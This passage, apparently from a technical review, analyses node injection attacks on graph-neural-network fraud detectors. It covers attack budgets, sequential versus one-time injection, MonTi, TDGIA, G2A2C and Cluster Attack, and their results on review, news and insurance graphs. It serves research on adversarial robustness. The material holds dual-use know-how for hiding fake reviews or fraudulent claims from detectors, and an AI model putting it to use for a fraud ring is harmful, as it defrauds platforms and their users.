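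The choice of attributes for the injected nodes matters more when attacking GAGA than when attacking CARE-GNN. Choi and colleagues also ran their attack on GossipCop-S with attributes copied from randomly chosen real articles. CARE-GNN still mislabelled 78% of the targets, compared with 89% under the full attack and 48% with no attack. GAGA mislabelled only 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack and 22% with no attack.

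An attacker can also influence a target without linking to it directly. In the earlier mean aggregation example, the target has four neighbours. If each neighbour has four links, an attack node linked to one of them lowers that neighbour's average from 1 to 0.6 in the first round. In the second round, the target averages this 0.6 with three values of 1 and drops to 0.9. If the attack node links to all four neighbours, the target drops to 0.6, the same value that one direct link would produce in a single round.

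Attack nodes can have an effect even with blank attributes. For a simplified GCN with two rounds, Kohli and Sikdar derive the change in the original nodes' outputs as

$$\Delta Z = S_v S_v^{\top} X W$$

where $S_v$ is the scaled table of links between original and attack nodes, $X$ holds the original nodes' attributes and $W$ the trained weights. The formula assumes that the old links keep their weights. In the first round, an attack node collects attributes from everything it is linked to, and in the second it passes them on. A gang could therefore link an attack node to its own fake review and to several honest ones, and the honest reviews' attributes would reach the fake one. This is one reason for attack methods to consider candidate nodes as well as targets.

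### What the budgets limit

With enough attack nodes, an attacker could outweigh the real nodes in any average, so experiments need node and edge budgets. Some also set a degree budget, which limits the number of edges on each attack node.

For a gang, the node budget represents the number of new reviews, articles or claims it can produce. The edge budget represents the number of relationships it can create between those records and the rest of the graph, for example by reviewing the same restaurants as its targets. The degree budget represents how well connected one record can plausibly be. The node budget is probably the closest to a gang's actual effort. In YelpChi, a review of a busy restaurant is automatically linked to every other review of that restaurant from the same month, so the gang neither chooses those edges individually nor spends extra effort on each one.

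Papers combine these limits in different ways and name them inconsistently. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* uses a single attack node and limits how many of its attributes can be non-zero. Its "edge budget" is a limit on the node's degree, which includes the compulsory link to the target. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) limits the number of attack nodes and the degree of each, which limits the total number of edges only indirectly.

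Zou and colleagues allow 500 attack nodes with up to 100 links each. The limit of 500 comes from KDD-CUP 2020, a competition in which teams attacked a graph of more than 600,000 papers. The limit of 100 links is high, since the average paper in that graph has about nine. Several of the competition's defences discarded nodes with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues gave their attack nodes at most 88.

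Fang and colleagues object to giving every attack node the same number of links, because a batch of new nodes with identical degrees is easy to spot. They draw each degree at random from the original graph and cap it at twice the average. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) also draws degrees from the existing graph and sets the node budget at 1% to 5% of the graph's size. On YelpChi, 5% would be about 2,300 reviews. A budget like this suits an attack on the whole classifier, but we can learn little from it about what one gang could do.

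### Budgets scaled to the gang

Choi and colleagues give each target set its own budget. They reason that the targets' connections reflect the gang's size and resources, so a better-connected gang should be able to add more. The node budget is

$$\Delta = \max\left(\lfloor \rho \cdot \min(B, \bar{B}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\ 1\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of targets plus all their direct neighbours, with each neighbour counted once. Members of a gang often share neighbours, so adding up their links would inflate the budget. The parameter $\rho$ sets how many attack nodes the gang gets per node counted. The count is capped at $\bar{B}$, the average of $B$ over all target sets in the graph, so a gang with unusually many neighbours gets no more attack nodes than an average one. Adding 0.5 and rounding down gives the nearest whole number.

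The edge budget is

$$\eta = \Delta \cdot \max\left(\lfloor \min(d_T,\ \xi \cdot \bar{d}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\ 1\right)$$

where $d_T$ is the average number of links of the targets and $\bar{d}$ that of all nodes in the graph. On average, an attack node therefore gets as many edges as a typical target, but never more than a fraction $\xi$ of the graph's average. The two maxima guarantee at least one attack node and at least one edge for each. Choi and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.05 on GossipCop-S and YelpChi and 0.2 on LifeIns, and $\xi$ to 0.1 on GossipCop-S and 0.5 on the other two.

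Suppose the gang's ten fake restaurant reviews have 390 neighbours between them and 120 links each on average. Then $B = 400$, which is below the average for YelpChi, and the node budget is $0.05 \times 400 = 20$. The average review has about 168 links, and half of that is 84. This is less than 120, so the cap applies and the edge budget is $20 \times 84 = 1{,}680$. If the targets had only 60 links each on average, the edge budget would be $20 \times 60 = 1{,}200$.

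An attack node can link to a given target only once, so linking all 20 attack nodes to all ten targets takes just 200 edges. With the worked example's values, this lowers the average around each target from 1 to $100/140$, or 0.71. Linking every pair of attack nodes takes another 190 edges, which leaves at least 1,290 for candidate nodes. If those edges go to 64 reviews that are neighbours of every target and also have 120 links each, each review drops to 0.71 too. That alone would lower a target's average by about 0.15 in the second round.

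Well-connected targets are less protected than the 40-neighbour example suggested, because the node budget grows with the number of neighbours. On YelpChi, a single target with 40 neighbours gets a budget of two attack nodes and one with 400 gets 20, so attack nodes can make up about 5% of the neighbours in both cases. Only gangs above the cap regain the protection.

The budgets in the main experiments, averaged over target sets, were as follows. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages.

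| Graph | Targets per test set | Attack nodes | New edges | Edges per attack node | Links per node in the original graph | Estimated highest share of attack nodes among a target's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 11.57 | 52.0 | 2,355.7 | 45 | 469 | 10% |
| YelpChi | 4.89 | 25.4 | 2,119.6 | 83 | 168 | 13% |
| LifeIns | 5.51 | 18.6 | 130.1 | 7 | 15 | 56% |

These budgets are tiny compared with the graphs. The attack nodes amount to 0.3% of the original nodes in GossipCop-S, less than 0.1% in YelpChi and less than 0.02% in LifeIns. But they outnumber the targets by between three and five to one, so a gang on YelpChi posts about 25 new reviews to hide five old ones. Zou and colleagues had one attack node for every 100 targets.

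The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every attack node links to every target and targets have as many links as the average node. By this estimate, the average in the worked example falls from 1 to about 0.80 on GossipCop-S, 0.74 on YelpChi and −0.11 on LifeIns. LifeIns is the only dataset where the attack nodes could outnumber a typical target's original neighbours. Linking every attack node to every target there would take about 103 of the 130 edges in the budget.

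A detector that keeps only half of each node's neighbours, as PC-GNN does and CARE-GNN does at first, could make these shares larger. If the filter keeps all the attack nodes, their share doubles to about 20% on GossipCop-S and 26% on YelpChi. On LifeIns, all the remaining neighbours could be attack nodes. If the filter removes the attack nodes, they no longer have any direct influence.

Gangs also differ widely from these averages. In a breakdown of 909 target sets from GossipCop-S, Choi and colleagues found 277 with a $B$ of 10 or less, each of which gets exactly one attack node. But these targets have at most nine neighbours each, far fewer than the average of 469, so one attack node linked to all the targets in a set would still make up at least 10% of each target's neighbours. Another 316 sets have a $B$ above 1,000. If the mean node budget of 52 applies to these 909 sets, the largest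 third must have had about 100 or more attack nodes each. If a larger gang has more success, part of the reason may be that it had more attack nodes.

### Fixed and adaptive degree budgets

The formula for $\eta$ sets the total number of edges but not how they are divided among the attack nodes. A fixed degree budget gives every attack node the same number, which would be 84 for the restaurant gang. MonTi, the attack Choi and colleagues propose, uses an adaptive degree budget. It first gives each attack node one link to a target, then scores all the remaining possible edges together and adds the highest-scoring ones until it reaches the total. Some attack nodes may therefore get only a few links while others get several times the average.

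Varying the degree of the injected nodes plausibly helps because, in a GCN, a node with few links affects each neighbour strongly, while one with many links reaches more of the gang at once, and the best attack may need both. Methods that add nodes one after another usually fix the degree because they have no information about how many links later nodes will need. Fang and colleagues' method adds nodes in sequence with varying degrees, so a fixed degree is not strictly necessary, but it draws the degrees at random rather than adapting them to the target.

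Choi and colleagues tested the benefit on GossipCop-S by comparing the full version of MonTi with one that has a fixed degree budget. The surrogate was a GCN in every case. They don't report how much the results varied between runs for this comparison, but they give the average and standard deviation of five runs for the main experiment, which has the same set-up.

| Misclassification rate (%) | Fixed degree budget | Adaptive degree budget | Gain | Adaptive, five runs in the main experiment |
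|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 87.28 | 88.78 | 1.50 | 88.40 ± 0.42 |
| PC-GNN | 88.66 | 89.90 | 1.24 | 89.36 ± 0.69 |
| GAGA | 42.17 | 43.70 | 1.53 | 41.34 ± 1.90 |

The gain for CARE-GNN is more than three times the standard deviation, and the gain for PC-GNN is a little under twice. For GAGA, it is smaller than the standard deviation. The adaptive figures in the comparison are all higher than the five-run averages, which suggests that they came from a favourable run. With the five-run averages instead, the gain shrinks to 1.1 points for CARE-GNN and 0.7 for PC-GNN, and the fixed budget does better by 0.8 for GAGA.

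The three gains are in the same direction, but they probably aren't independent, because the attacker designs the attack on one surrogate and can then use the same attack nodes against all three detectors. Adaptive degree budgets may well help a little, at least against CARE-GNN. But they explain very little of MonTi's effect, since MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by 39 points even with a fixed budget.

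### When more nodes stop helping

*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* raised each of three limits separately on small citation graphs and found that the number of attack nodes mattered most, followed by the number of edges per node. A GCN's accuracy fell below 50% with twice the original edges per node on Citeseer and 2.5 times on Cora. Allowing more non-zero attributes mattered least, and raising that limit beyond 1.5 times its original value had no further effect. The ranking fits the GCN arithmetic, in which each extra link from the same node counts for less.

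An attack's success does not always grow in proportion to the number of nodes it may add. Kohli and Sikdar ran TDGIA, an attack by Zou and colleagues, against a simplified GCN with different numbers of attack nodes. The total number of edges was in line with the original graph's average degree. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points.

| Attack nodes as a share of the graph | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
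|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| Citeseer | 0.0 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Pubmed | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

On Cora, increasing the attack nodes from 1% to 5% multiplied the damage by eleven. This is probably because small shifts leave most nodes on the correct side of the decision boundary, and accuracy drops only when nodes cross it. Going from 5% to 10% less than doubled the damage on all three graphs, and increased it by only a third on Pubmed.

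Zou and colleagues saw no such slowdown when they raised the number of attack nodes from 500 to 2,000. Accuracy kept falling for every model they tested, and for several it fell below 10%. But even 2,000 attack nodes are few for about 50,000 targets. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 14 links per paper, 500 attack nodes with 100 links each can give every target about one new neighbour, which makes up 7% of its neighbours. With 2,000 attack nodes, the share is still only about 23%.

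The evidence for fraud detectors comes from GossipCop-S, where Choi and colleagues varied $\rho$ and $\xi$ with a GCN as the surrogate. The misclassification rates of CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA all rose sharply at first and then levelled off. Dilution can't be the main reason they levelled off, because when attack nodes make up only a tenth of a target's neighbours, doubling their number still nearly doubles their share.

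CARE-GNN and PC-GNN already mislabelled nearly 90% of targets at the standard budget, so a larger budget could add few more. Extra edges also help less once every attack node is linked to every target, because they can then add only indirect influence. On GossipCop-S, linking them all takes about 600 edges on average, roughly a quarter of the standard budget.

GAGA mislabelled only about 41% of the targets at the standard budget, so its error rate presumably levelled off while it still labelled many targets correctly. This may be because of how it groups neighbours. All the attack nodes go into the unknown group, however many the gang adds, and the vectors for the target's known fraudulent and known benign direct neighbours do not change.

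## Adding nodes one after another or all at once

The budgets limit how many attack nodes and edges a gang may add, but an attack method still has to choose them. In sequential injection, the method adds one attack node or a small batch and fixes its attributes and edges before choosing the next. In one-time injection, it generates all the attack nodes and their edges together. Choi and colleagues present one-time injection as a main advantage of MonTi over earlier attacks.

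Both terms describe how a program computes the attack, not when the gang carries it out. A gang could compute 25 fake reviews all at once and still post them over several weeks.

### A two-node example

Suppose the gang wants to hide six fake reviews, targets 1 to 6, and can add two attack nodes with one edge each. Three existing reviews are candidates for those edges. Review X is linked to targets 1, 2 and 3, review Y to targets 4, 5 and 6, and review Z to targets 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose also that connecting one attack node to a candidate hides every target linked to that candidate.

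If the gang had only one attack node, the best place for it would be Z, where it hides four targets. A sequential method that always takes the largest immediate gain therefore starts with Z. The second node, at either X or Y, can then hide only one more target, for a total of five. A method that chooses both places at once would pick X and Y and hide all six.

The sequential method does worse here because it looks only one step ahead. It could have added X and then Y. Given the same budgets, a sequential method can produce any graph that a one-time method can, and one that estimates what later nodes will contribute could find the better pair. One-time injection doesn't guarantee the best result either, because a realistic attack has too many combinations to check, so the method has to search approximately.

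A method can also generate an attack node's attributes first and then pick edges to suit them, pick the edges first and then tune the attributes, or generate both together. Attributes and edges depend on each other, since an attack node that resembles an honest hotel review might help to hide a fake hotel review but not a fake restaurant review. Choi and colleagues criticise earlier methods both for adding nodes in sequence and for generating attributes and edges in sequence, but a method could do one without the other.

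### TDGIA and Cluster Attack choose the links first

TDGIA, the attack by Zou and colleagues, looks for weak points in the graph and then designs attributes to exploit them. It adds attack nodes in batches. For each batch, it scores every target $v$ by

$$\mu_v = (\alpha p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the score based on the target's number of links, $p_v$ is the probability that a surrogate model gives to the target's original label, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The new attack nodes link to the highest-scoring targets. TDGIA recalculates $p_v$ on the enlarged graph before each batch, so targets that earlier attack nodes have already pushed towards the wrong label lose priority. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the factor in front of $\lambda_v$ drops from 0.95 to 0.55 when $p_v$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

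Once the links are in place, TDGIA adjusts the attack nodes' attributes step by step to lower $p_v$. Minimising $\ln p_v$ directly would work badly, because its gradient is $1/p_v$, which is 2 for a target at 0.5 and 100 for one at 0.01. The adjustments would then mostly serve targets that the attack has already fooled. Zou and colleagues instead minimise the average over all targets of

$$\max(r + \ln p_v,\ 0)^2$$

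which is zero once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$. With $r = 2$, a target stops counting at a probability of about 0.14. They also pass each attribute through a sine function to keep it within the permitted range. Simply cutting off values at the limits would leave some attributes stuck there, since the gradient beyond a limit is zero.

TDGIA adds nodes in batches of configurable size. The attack is fully sequential if each batch has one node, and one-time if a single batch contains the whole node budget.

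*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) is based on the idea that one attack node can hide several targets if they are vulnerable to the same attributes. Each target gets exactly one new link, and attack nodes are not linked to each other because the researchers consider connected attack nodes easier to detect. Choosing the links therefore means sorting the targets into groups, with one attack node for each group.

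The method first links a trial attack node to a single target and looks for the most damaging attributes. If attributes are discrete, it flips them one at a time and keeps each flip that strengthens the attack. If they are continuous, it tries small random changes to estimate the best direction. It repeats this for every target, then uses k-means clustering to group targets whose most damaging attributes are similar. Each group's attack node starts with the average of those attributes, and the method then improves the attack nodes one after another.

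Cluster Attack uses clustering to set the links of all the attack nodes at once. Only its last step is sequential, although Choi and colleagues classify the whole method as sequential.

Wang, Hao and colleagues' attacker sees only the targets, their neighbours and the attack nodes, so it needs much less of the graph than the attacker in MonTi's experiments, but it needs many responses from the victim model. In the tests on discrete data, the number of queries was the number of attributes multiplied by the total number of targets and attack nodes. For ten targets and four attack nodes on Cora, which has 1,433 attributes, this comes to about 20,000 queries.

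### G2A2C and TIRBA make one decision at a time

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) treats the attack as a game in which each added edge is a move. Its method, G2A2C, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. A small GNN generates an attack node's attributes from the target's surroundings. A second network uses those attributes to give every possible neighbour a probability. The method draws one neighbour, adds the link to the graph, and repeats the draw until the node reaches its degree budget, then starts another attack node. The attack stops as soon as the target's label changes.

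After each new edge, the method queries the victim model and receives the reward

$$r_t = L(G'_{t+1}) - L(G'_t)$$

where $L$ is the victim's error on the target, measured against the label it gave before the attack, and $G'_t$ is the graph before the edge. An attack node without links changes nothing, so generating one brings no reward. The intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up, which leaves the total rise in error, plus a bonus if the label changes. A third network, the value predictor, estimates this final outcome from the current graph.

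Because G2A2C trains on final outcomes, it can account for later rewards when it adds a node. In the two-node example, linking to X brings a smaller first reward than linking to Z but a larger total after the second node, so a well-trained value predictor would score X higher. Whether G2A2C finds such sequences in practice depends on how many it can try during training.

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* introduced TIRBA, an attack of the same kind, in July 2026. It also generates attributes first and edges second, but the two networks that do this exchange information halfway through. To give the search a starting direction, TIRBA finds the label to which the victim model assigns the second-highest probability for the target, averages the attributes of known nodes with that label, and shifts the attack node's attributes towards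 this average. For a flagged review and a detector with two labels, the second label is "benign". Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than any other change tested.

TIRBA did well in its main tests. On Cora, a GCN misclassified 64% of targets after the attack, compared with 33% for G2A2C and 20% with no attack. But each attack added only one node with one edge, which TIRBA always uses to link the node to the target. The network that selects further edges was therefore not used, and the results tested how well TIRBA generates attributes, not how well it plans several nodes.

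The results are also hard to compare with those of Choi and colleagues. When the random attack added one node with one edge to PubMed, a GCN misclassified 63% of targets in TIRBA's tests but only 25% in Choi and colleagues' tests. Error rates without an attack were almost the same, so the two random attacks must have differed in some other way.

### G-NIA generates an attack node in one pass

TDGIA and Cluster Attack repeat their search for every new target set. G-NIA (2021) instead trains a generator that can produce an attack node for targets it has not seen. According to Choi and colleagues, one module generates the node's attributes, another generates its edges, and G-NIA trains the two jointly.

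G-NIA generates a single attack node, so Choi and colleagues had to extend it to compare it with MonTi. They first tried sequential injection, but it ran out of memory, so they switched to one-time injection. For each attack node, they added a different set of random numbers to the attribute module's input, presumably to make the nodes differ, since the generator would otherwise get the same input each time. The extended version summarises a gang by averaging its targets' representations and does not account for links between attack nodes.

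| Method | Order of attack nodes | Order within an attack node |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | in batches | edges, then attributes |
| Cluster Attack | links for all nodes at once, attributes node by node | edges, then attributes |
| G2A2C | one after another | attributes, then edges one by one |
| TIRBA | a single node in the main tests | attributes, then edges |
| G-NIA | a single node, extended to one-time injection | attributes, then edges |
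| MonTi | all at once | attributes and edges from the same representation |

### How MonTi builds an attack

MonTi considers the targets, the attack nodes and a selection of candidate nodes. The candidates come from the existing nodes up to two steps away from a target. If there are more than 128 of them, MonTi gives each node $v$ the score

$$J(v) = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\sigma\left([\,q_v \,\|\, m_v \,\|\, h_v \,\|\, h_T\,]\right)\right)$$

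and keeps the 128 highest. The bars join four vectors end to end. The vector $q_v$ represents the node's attributes, $m_v$ its number of links and how many of them lead to targets, $h_v$ its representation in the surrogate GNN, and $h_T$ the average representation of the targets. MLP is a small neural network that MonTi trains along with its other parts.

Next, MonTi turns every target and candidate into a vector of 64 numbers, based on its attributes, number of links and surrogate representation. Each attack node starts as 64 random numbers. MonTi adds a learned marker to each vector to identify the node as a target, candidate or attack node, then feeds all the vectors into a transformer. Each of the transformer's six layers updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, and training determines the weights.

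This exchange lets the attack nodes take on different tasks. In the two-node example, one attack node's vector could move towards X and the other's towards Y, because each is computed with information about the other. For an average gang on GossipCop-S, the transformer processes about 192 vectors: 12 targets, 128 candidates and 52 attack nodes.

MonTi then calculates attributes and edges from the final vectors. For continuous attributes, it converts each attack node's vector into numbers between 0 and 1 and scales them to the range found in the original graph. If an attribute runs from 0 to 8, 0.25 becomes 2. For discrete attributes, it gives each attack node the highest-scoring ones, as many as an average node has.

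For the edges, MonTi transforms all the final vectors once more and fills in a matrix with one row for each attack node and one column for each target, candidate and attack node. The entry $e_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here is a small invented example with two attack nodes, two targets and one candidate:

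| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Candidate | Attack node B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack node A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attack node B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |

Suppose there are two attack nodes, A and B, and the edge budget is four. MonTi first links each attack node to its highest-scoring target, so that neither is cut off from the original graph. Node A gets target 1 and node B gets target 2. MonTi then ranks the remaining possible edges from both nodes together and takes the best two. If both belong to node A, it ends up with three links and node B with one. A fixed degree budget would have given them two each, though on GossipCop-S the adaptive version gained only about one percentage point over the fixed one.

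In this step, MonTi selects a larger share of the possible edges on some graphs than on others. With 128 candidates, an average gang on GossipCop-S has about 8,600 possible edges and uses 27% of them. On YelpChi, it uses 58%.

### Training with Gumbel-Top-k and a margin loss

Selecting the edges with the highest scores causes a problem in training. If only the top 2,356 edges are selected, slightly raising the score of the edge ranked 3,000th doesn't change the attacked graph. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which scores to raise.

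Gumbel-Top-k adds random noise to the scores before ranking them, so the attack sometimes selects low-scoring edges and can test whether they are useful. To calculate gradients, it uses a smooth version of the selection that treats each edge as partly present, although the attacked graph contains only whole edges.

MonTi multiplies the noise by 10 at first and by 0.01 after roughly 15 rounds of training. Edge scores lie between −1 and 1, so the early selections are close to random and the later ones follow the scores almost exactly. MonTi uses the same technique to select candidates and discrete attributes.

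The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max\left(s'_{t,1} - s'_{t,0},\ 0\right)$$

where $s'_{t,1}$ and $s'_{t,0}$ are the fraud and benign scores that the surrogate gives target $t$ after the attack. A target with a fraud score of 2.0 and a benign score of 1.5 adds 0.5 to the sum. Once its benign score is the higher one, it adds nothing, and training concentrates on the other targets. This kind of objective is called a margin loss, although here it demands no safety margin. MonTi has no incentive to push a target far past the surrogate's boundary, even though the victim's boundary may lie somewhere else.

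Choi and colleagues say that MonTi captures how attributes and edges depend on each other. The mechanism is fairly indirect, because MonTi calculates both from the same vectors but does not use the finished attributes as input to the edge scores. In G2A2C, the network that draws the edges receives the attributes. MonTi's shared vectors may still work better after training, but no published test compares them with a version that generates attributes first and then edges.

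### What happens with random attributes or edges

Choi and colleagues tested MonTi with parts replaced or removed on GossipCop-S, with a GCN as the surrogate.

| Misclassification rate (%) | No attack | Random attributes | Random edges | No candidate nodes | Random candidate nodes | Full MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 78.18 | 79.64 | 88.20 | 88.25 | 88.78 |
| PC-GNN | 55.62 | 77.81 | 81.40 | 88.96 | 88.38 | 89.90 |
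| GAGA | 21.68 | 25.70 | 39.33 | 40.67 | 39.13 | 43.70 |

MonTi kept 75% to 80% of its effect on all three detectors when the edges between the attack nodes and the other nodes were random. Choosing the edges across the whole matrix, the part of MonTi most closely tied to one-time injection, therefore accounts for only 20% to 25% of its effect.

Attributes matter about as much for CARE-GNN and somewhat more for PC-GNN. They are crucial for GAGA, where the attack kept only 18% of its effect when it used attributes copied from random real articles. Such articles probably already resemble the average of GAGA's unknown group, so adding more of them changes that average very little.

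No version had both random attributes and random edges, so it is unclear how much of the effect on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN comes from careful design and how much a gang could achieve just by surrounding its targets with 52 ordinary articles.

The candidate nodes contributed little. Leaving them out weakened the attack by less than one percentage point on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, even though an average gang then has only about 1,900 possible edges and cannot use its full budget of 2,356. The drop on GAGA was 3 points, but it is less than one if the comparison uses MonTi's five-run average of 41.34%.

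Other changes had effects of similar size. Removing the markers for the three roles caused a drop of about 3 points on each detector, and leaving out the number of links caused a drop of between 1 and 5 points.

### Runtime and memory

One-time injection has a clearer advantage in memory and computation. A sequential method trained on the final result has to store every intermediate step to trace that result back to early choices. For an average gang on YelpChi, G2A2C would need about 25 steps for nodes and 2,120 for edges. Choi and colleagues report that G2A2C ran out of memory in most of their tests because it stores these complete sequences. MonTi calculates all the edge scores in a single matrix multiplication.

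They also measured total runtime and peak memory on a graphics processor, with a GCN as the surrogate and GAGA as the victim.

| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonTi | 1,700 s, 6.2 GiB | 1,417 s, 1.9 GiB | 153 s, 3.5 GiB |
| G-NIA | 14,880 s, 13.1 GiB | 7,631 s, 1.7 GiB | 1,359 s, 3.5 GiB |
| TDGIA | 9,874 s, 2.4 GiB | 1,397 s, 2.2 GiB | 3,171 s, 3.9 GiB |
| Cluster Attack | 3,686 s, 2.2 GiB | 1,158 s, 2.2 GiB | unfinished after 5 days |
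| G2A2C | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

MonTi was by far the fastest on GossipCop-S and LifeIns. On YelpChi, TDGIA took about as long as MonTi, and Cluster Attack was faster. Choi and colleagues state that MonTi needed between 11% and 93% of the other methods' time, but their measurements range from 5% to 122%.

Almost all of MonTi's large speed advantage over G-NIA comes from training, which took 1,581 seconds for MonTi and 14,757 for G-NIA on GossipCop-S. Once trained, they took nearly the same time to produce the attacks, 119 seconds for MonTi and 123 for G-NIA. One-time injection cannot explain the advantage, because both methods used it.

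The totals also favour trained generators, because they spread the training time over hundreds of gangs. TDGIA needs no training apart from the surrogate. If the 909 target sets in the published breakdown of GossipCop-S are the test sets, TDGIA took about 11 seconds for each. TDGIA would produce an attack for a single gang long before MonTi had finished training, although a much weaker one.

### Does one-time injection make the attack stronger?

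In the slides for their conference talk, Choi and colleagues argue that sequential methods, which choose each node without knowing the later steps, are less flexible in exploring different structures. The two-node example shows the concern is reasonable. MonTi beat the earlier methods in nearly all of the experiments, but those experiments do not show that one-time injection is the reason.

G-NIA, the strongest of the earlier methods, also ran as a one-time attack, so comparing it with MonTi holds the order of injection constant. The two methods differ in the rest of their design, including MonTi's transformer, its links between attack nodes and its candidates two steps away.

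The 277 smallest gangs in GossipCop-S serve as a control because each gets exactly one attack node, which makes sequential and one-time injection identical. On these gangs, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for G-NIA. On GAGA, the increases were 11.6 and 1.4. MonTi must therefore have some advantage other than coordinating several nodes. Its lead is larger on bigger gangs, which would be consistent with a benefit from coordination, but bigger gangs also give MonTi more edges to place between attack nodes.

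TDGIA and Cluster Attack may have had a different handicap. TDGIA's published algorithm links attack nodes only to targets. An average gang on YelpChi has about five targets and 25 attack nodes, so TDGIA could add at most 124 edges out of a budget of roughly 2,120. Cluster Attack allows one edge per target, so it would add five. Choi and colleagues gave all methods the same budgets but describe no changes that would let these two use their full edge budgets. If they kept the published rules, MonTi's advantage over both may be largely due to the larger number of edges it could add.

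The closest thing to a direct test, however, favors adding nodes one after another. Wang, Hao and colleagues ran two versions of Nettack with four attack nodes on citation graphs. One added all four nodes before choosing their links, and the other added the nodes sequentially. The sequential version had the higher success rate in all eight settings, by 7 to 17 percentage points on Cora and by 1 to 6 on Citeseer. The smallest differences could be chance, but those on Cora are too large and consistent for that. Because both versions of Nettack pick their changes one at a time, the result is only weak evidence about a method like MonTi that scores all the edges together.

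A proper test would change only the order. Researchers could run MonTi with all 52 attack nodes at once, in four batches of 13, and one by one, updating the surrogate's representations after each batch. The candidates, total number of edges and tuning effort would have to stay the same. Each order would also need to be tested with both a fixed and an adaptive degree budget, to separate the effect of the order from that of the budget. Training each batch only on its immediate effect would avoid the memory problem, but would test only shortsighted sequential injection. A fairer version would add a value predictor like G2A2C's, perhaps on smaller gangs. TDGIA would allow a simpler test because it already has a setting for batch size.

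### When an attacker can see the responses

So far, the sequential attacker has learned nothing from the victim between nodes, so they could plan the whole sequence in advance, and an ideal one-time method would do at least as well. This may not hold if the attacker can see the victim's responses, because they can then adapt later nodes to the responses to earlier ones.

Suppose a gang can add three attack nodes and doesn't know which of two equally likely detectors the platform uses. Type P nodes work only against the first detector, type Q nodes work only against the second, and hiding the target takes two nodes of the right type. If the gang adds all three nodes at once, it has to choose a mix in advance, such as two P and one Q, which succeeds half the time. If it adds them one after another, it can succeed against either detector by adding one P and checking the target's fraud score,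 then adding another P if the score has dropped or two Q if it hasn't.

The advantage depends on the attacker seeing the score. If the platform reveals only the label, the target still counts as fraud after the first node in both cases, so the attacker learns nothing. The attacker can still stop once the label changes, as G2A2C does, which avoids adding unnecessary nodes.

Choi and colleagues' results include one possible example of such an advantage. On LifeIns, PC-GNN misclassified 20.1% of targets under G2A2C and 19.8% under MonTi with a GCN surrogate. G2A2C's results were identical when the surrogate changed, which suggests that it was querying the victim directly. The difference between the two attacks is too small to be strong evidence, since MonTi's results varied by about 0.3 points between runs. But G2A2C roughly matched MonTi here, even though it performed far worse than MonTi when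 both attacked a GCN, which MonTi's surrogate closely resembled.

Responses can also be hard to collect. The original Cluster Attack would need about 39,000 queries for an average gang on LifeIns, which has 1,611 attributes, according to Wang, Hao and colleagues' formula. Each query returns a score for a trial version of the graph, and a gang without a copy of the insurer's model would have to file real claims to create each version.

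## How often the attacks fool fraud detectors

Choi and colleagues measured their highest average misclassification rate for a specialised detector, 94.21%, when they attacked PC-GNN on YelpChi. The average covers all the gangs in the graph. But PC-GNN already labelled 59.13% of those fake reviews benign before any attack, so the attack added only about 35 percentage points. An attacked rate therefore shows the attack's effect only when compared with the clean rate, the share of targets that the detector misses on the original graph.

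### How Choi and colleagues measured success

The experiments cover 27 combinations of graph, surrogate and victim. In 18 of them (six detectors on three graphs), the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. In the other nine, the surrogate was a GCN and the victim was CARE-GNN, PC-GNN or GAGA. All the methods had the same budgets, which averaged between 19 and 52 attack nodes per gang.

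Choi and colleagues ran every experiment five times and report the average and standard deviation. They give no standard deviation for the clean rates and mention only one trained victim model of each type, so the five runs were presumably five attacks on the same model. If so, the standard deviations measure how much the attack varies from run to run, but not how much the result would change if the platform retrained its detector.

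The rates are averages over target sets, weighted by size. If an attack hides both reviews of a two-review gang and two of the eight reviews of another gang, the weighted rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. An unweighted average would be 62.5%. The target sets overlap, and a fake article in five sets counts five times, so the GossipCop-S results mostly reflect articles that many users shared.

### MonTi against the specialised detectors

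These are MonTi's results. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of targets caught before the attack that the detector missed afterwards. It assumes that the attack did not expose any targets the detector had previously missed.

| Graph | Detector | No attack (%) | MonTi, GCN surrogate (%) | MonTi, matched surrogate (%) | Caught targets that MonTi hid with a GCN surrogate (%) |
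|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 88.40 | 90.15 | 78 |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.62 | 89.36 | 90.12 | 76 |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.68 | 41.34 | 46.94 | 25 |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.79 | 55.59 | 31.92 | 37 |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.13 | 94.21 | 69.93 | 86 |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.00 | 29.63 | 37.66 | 2 |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.42 | 18.63 | 26.80 | 3 |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.17 | 19.78 | 20.64 | 4 |
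| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.68 | 27.25 | 35.03 | 14 |

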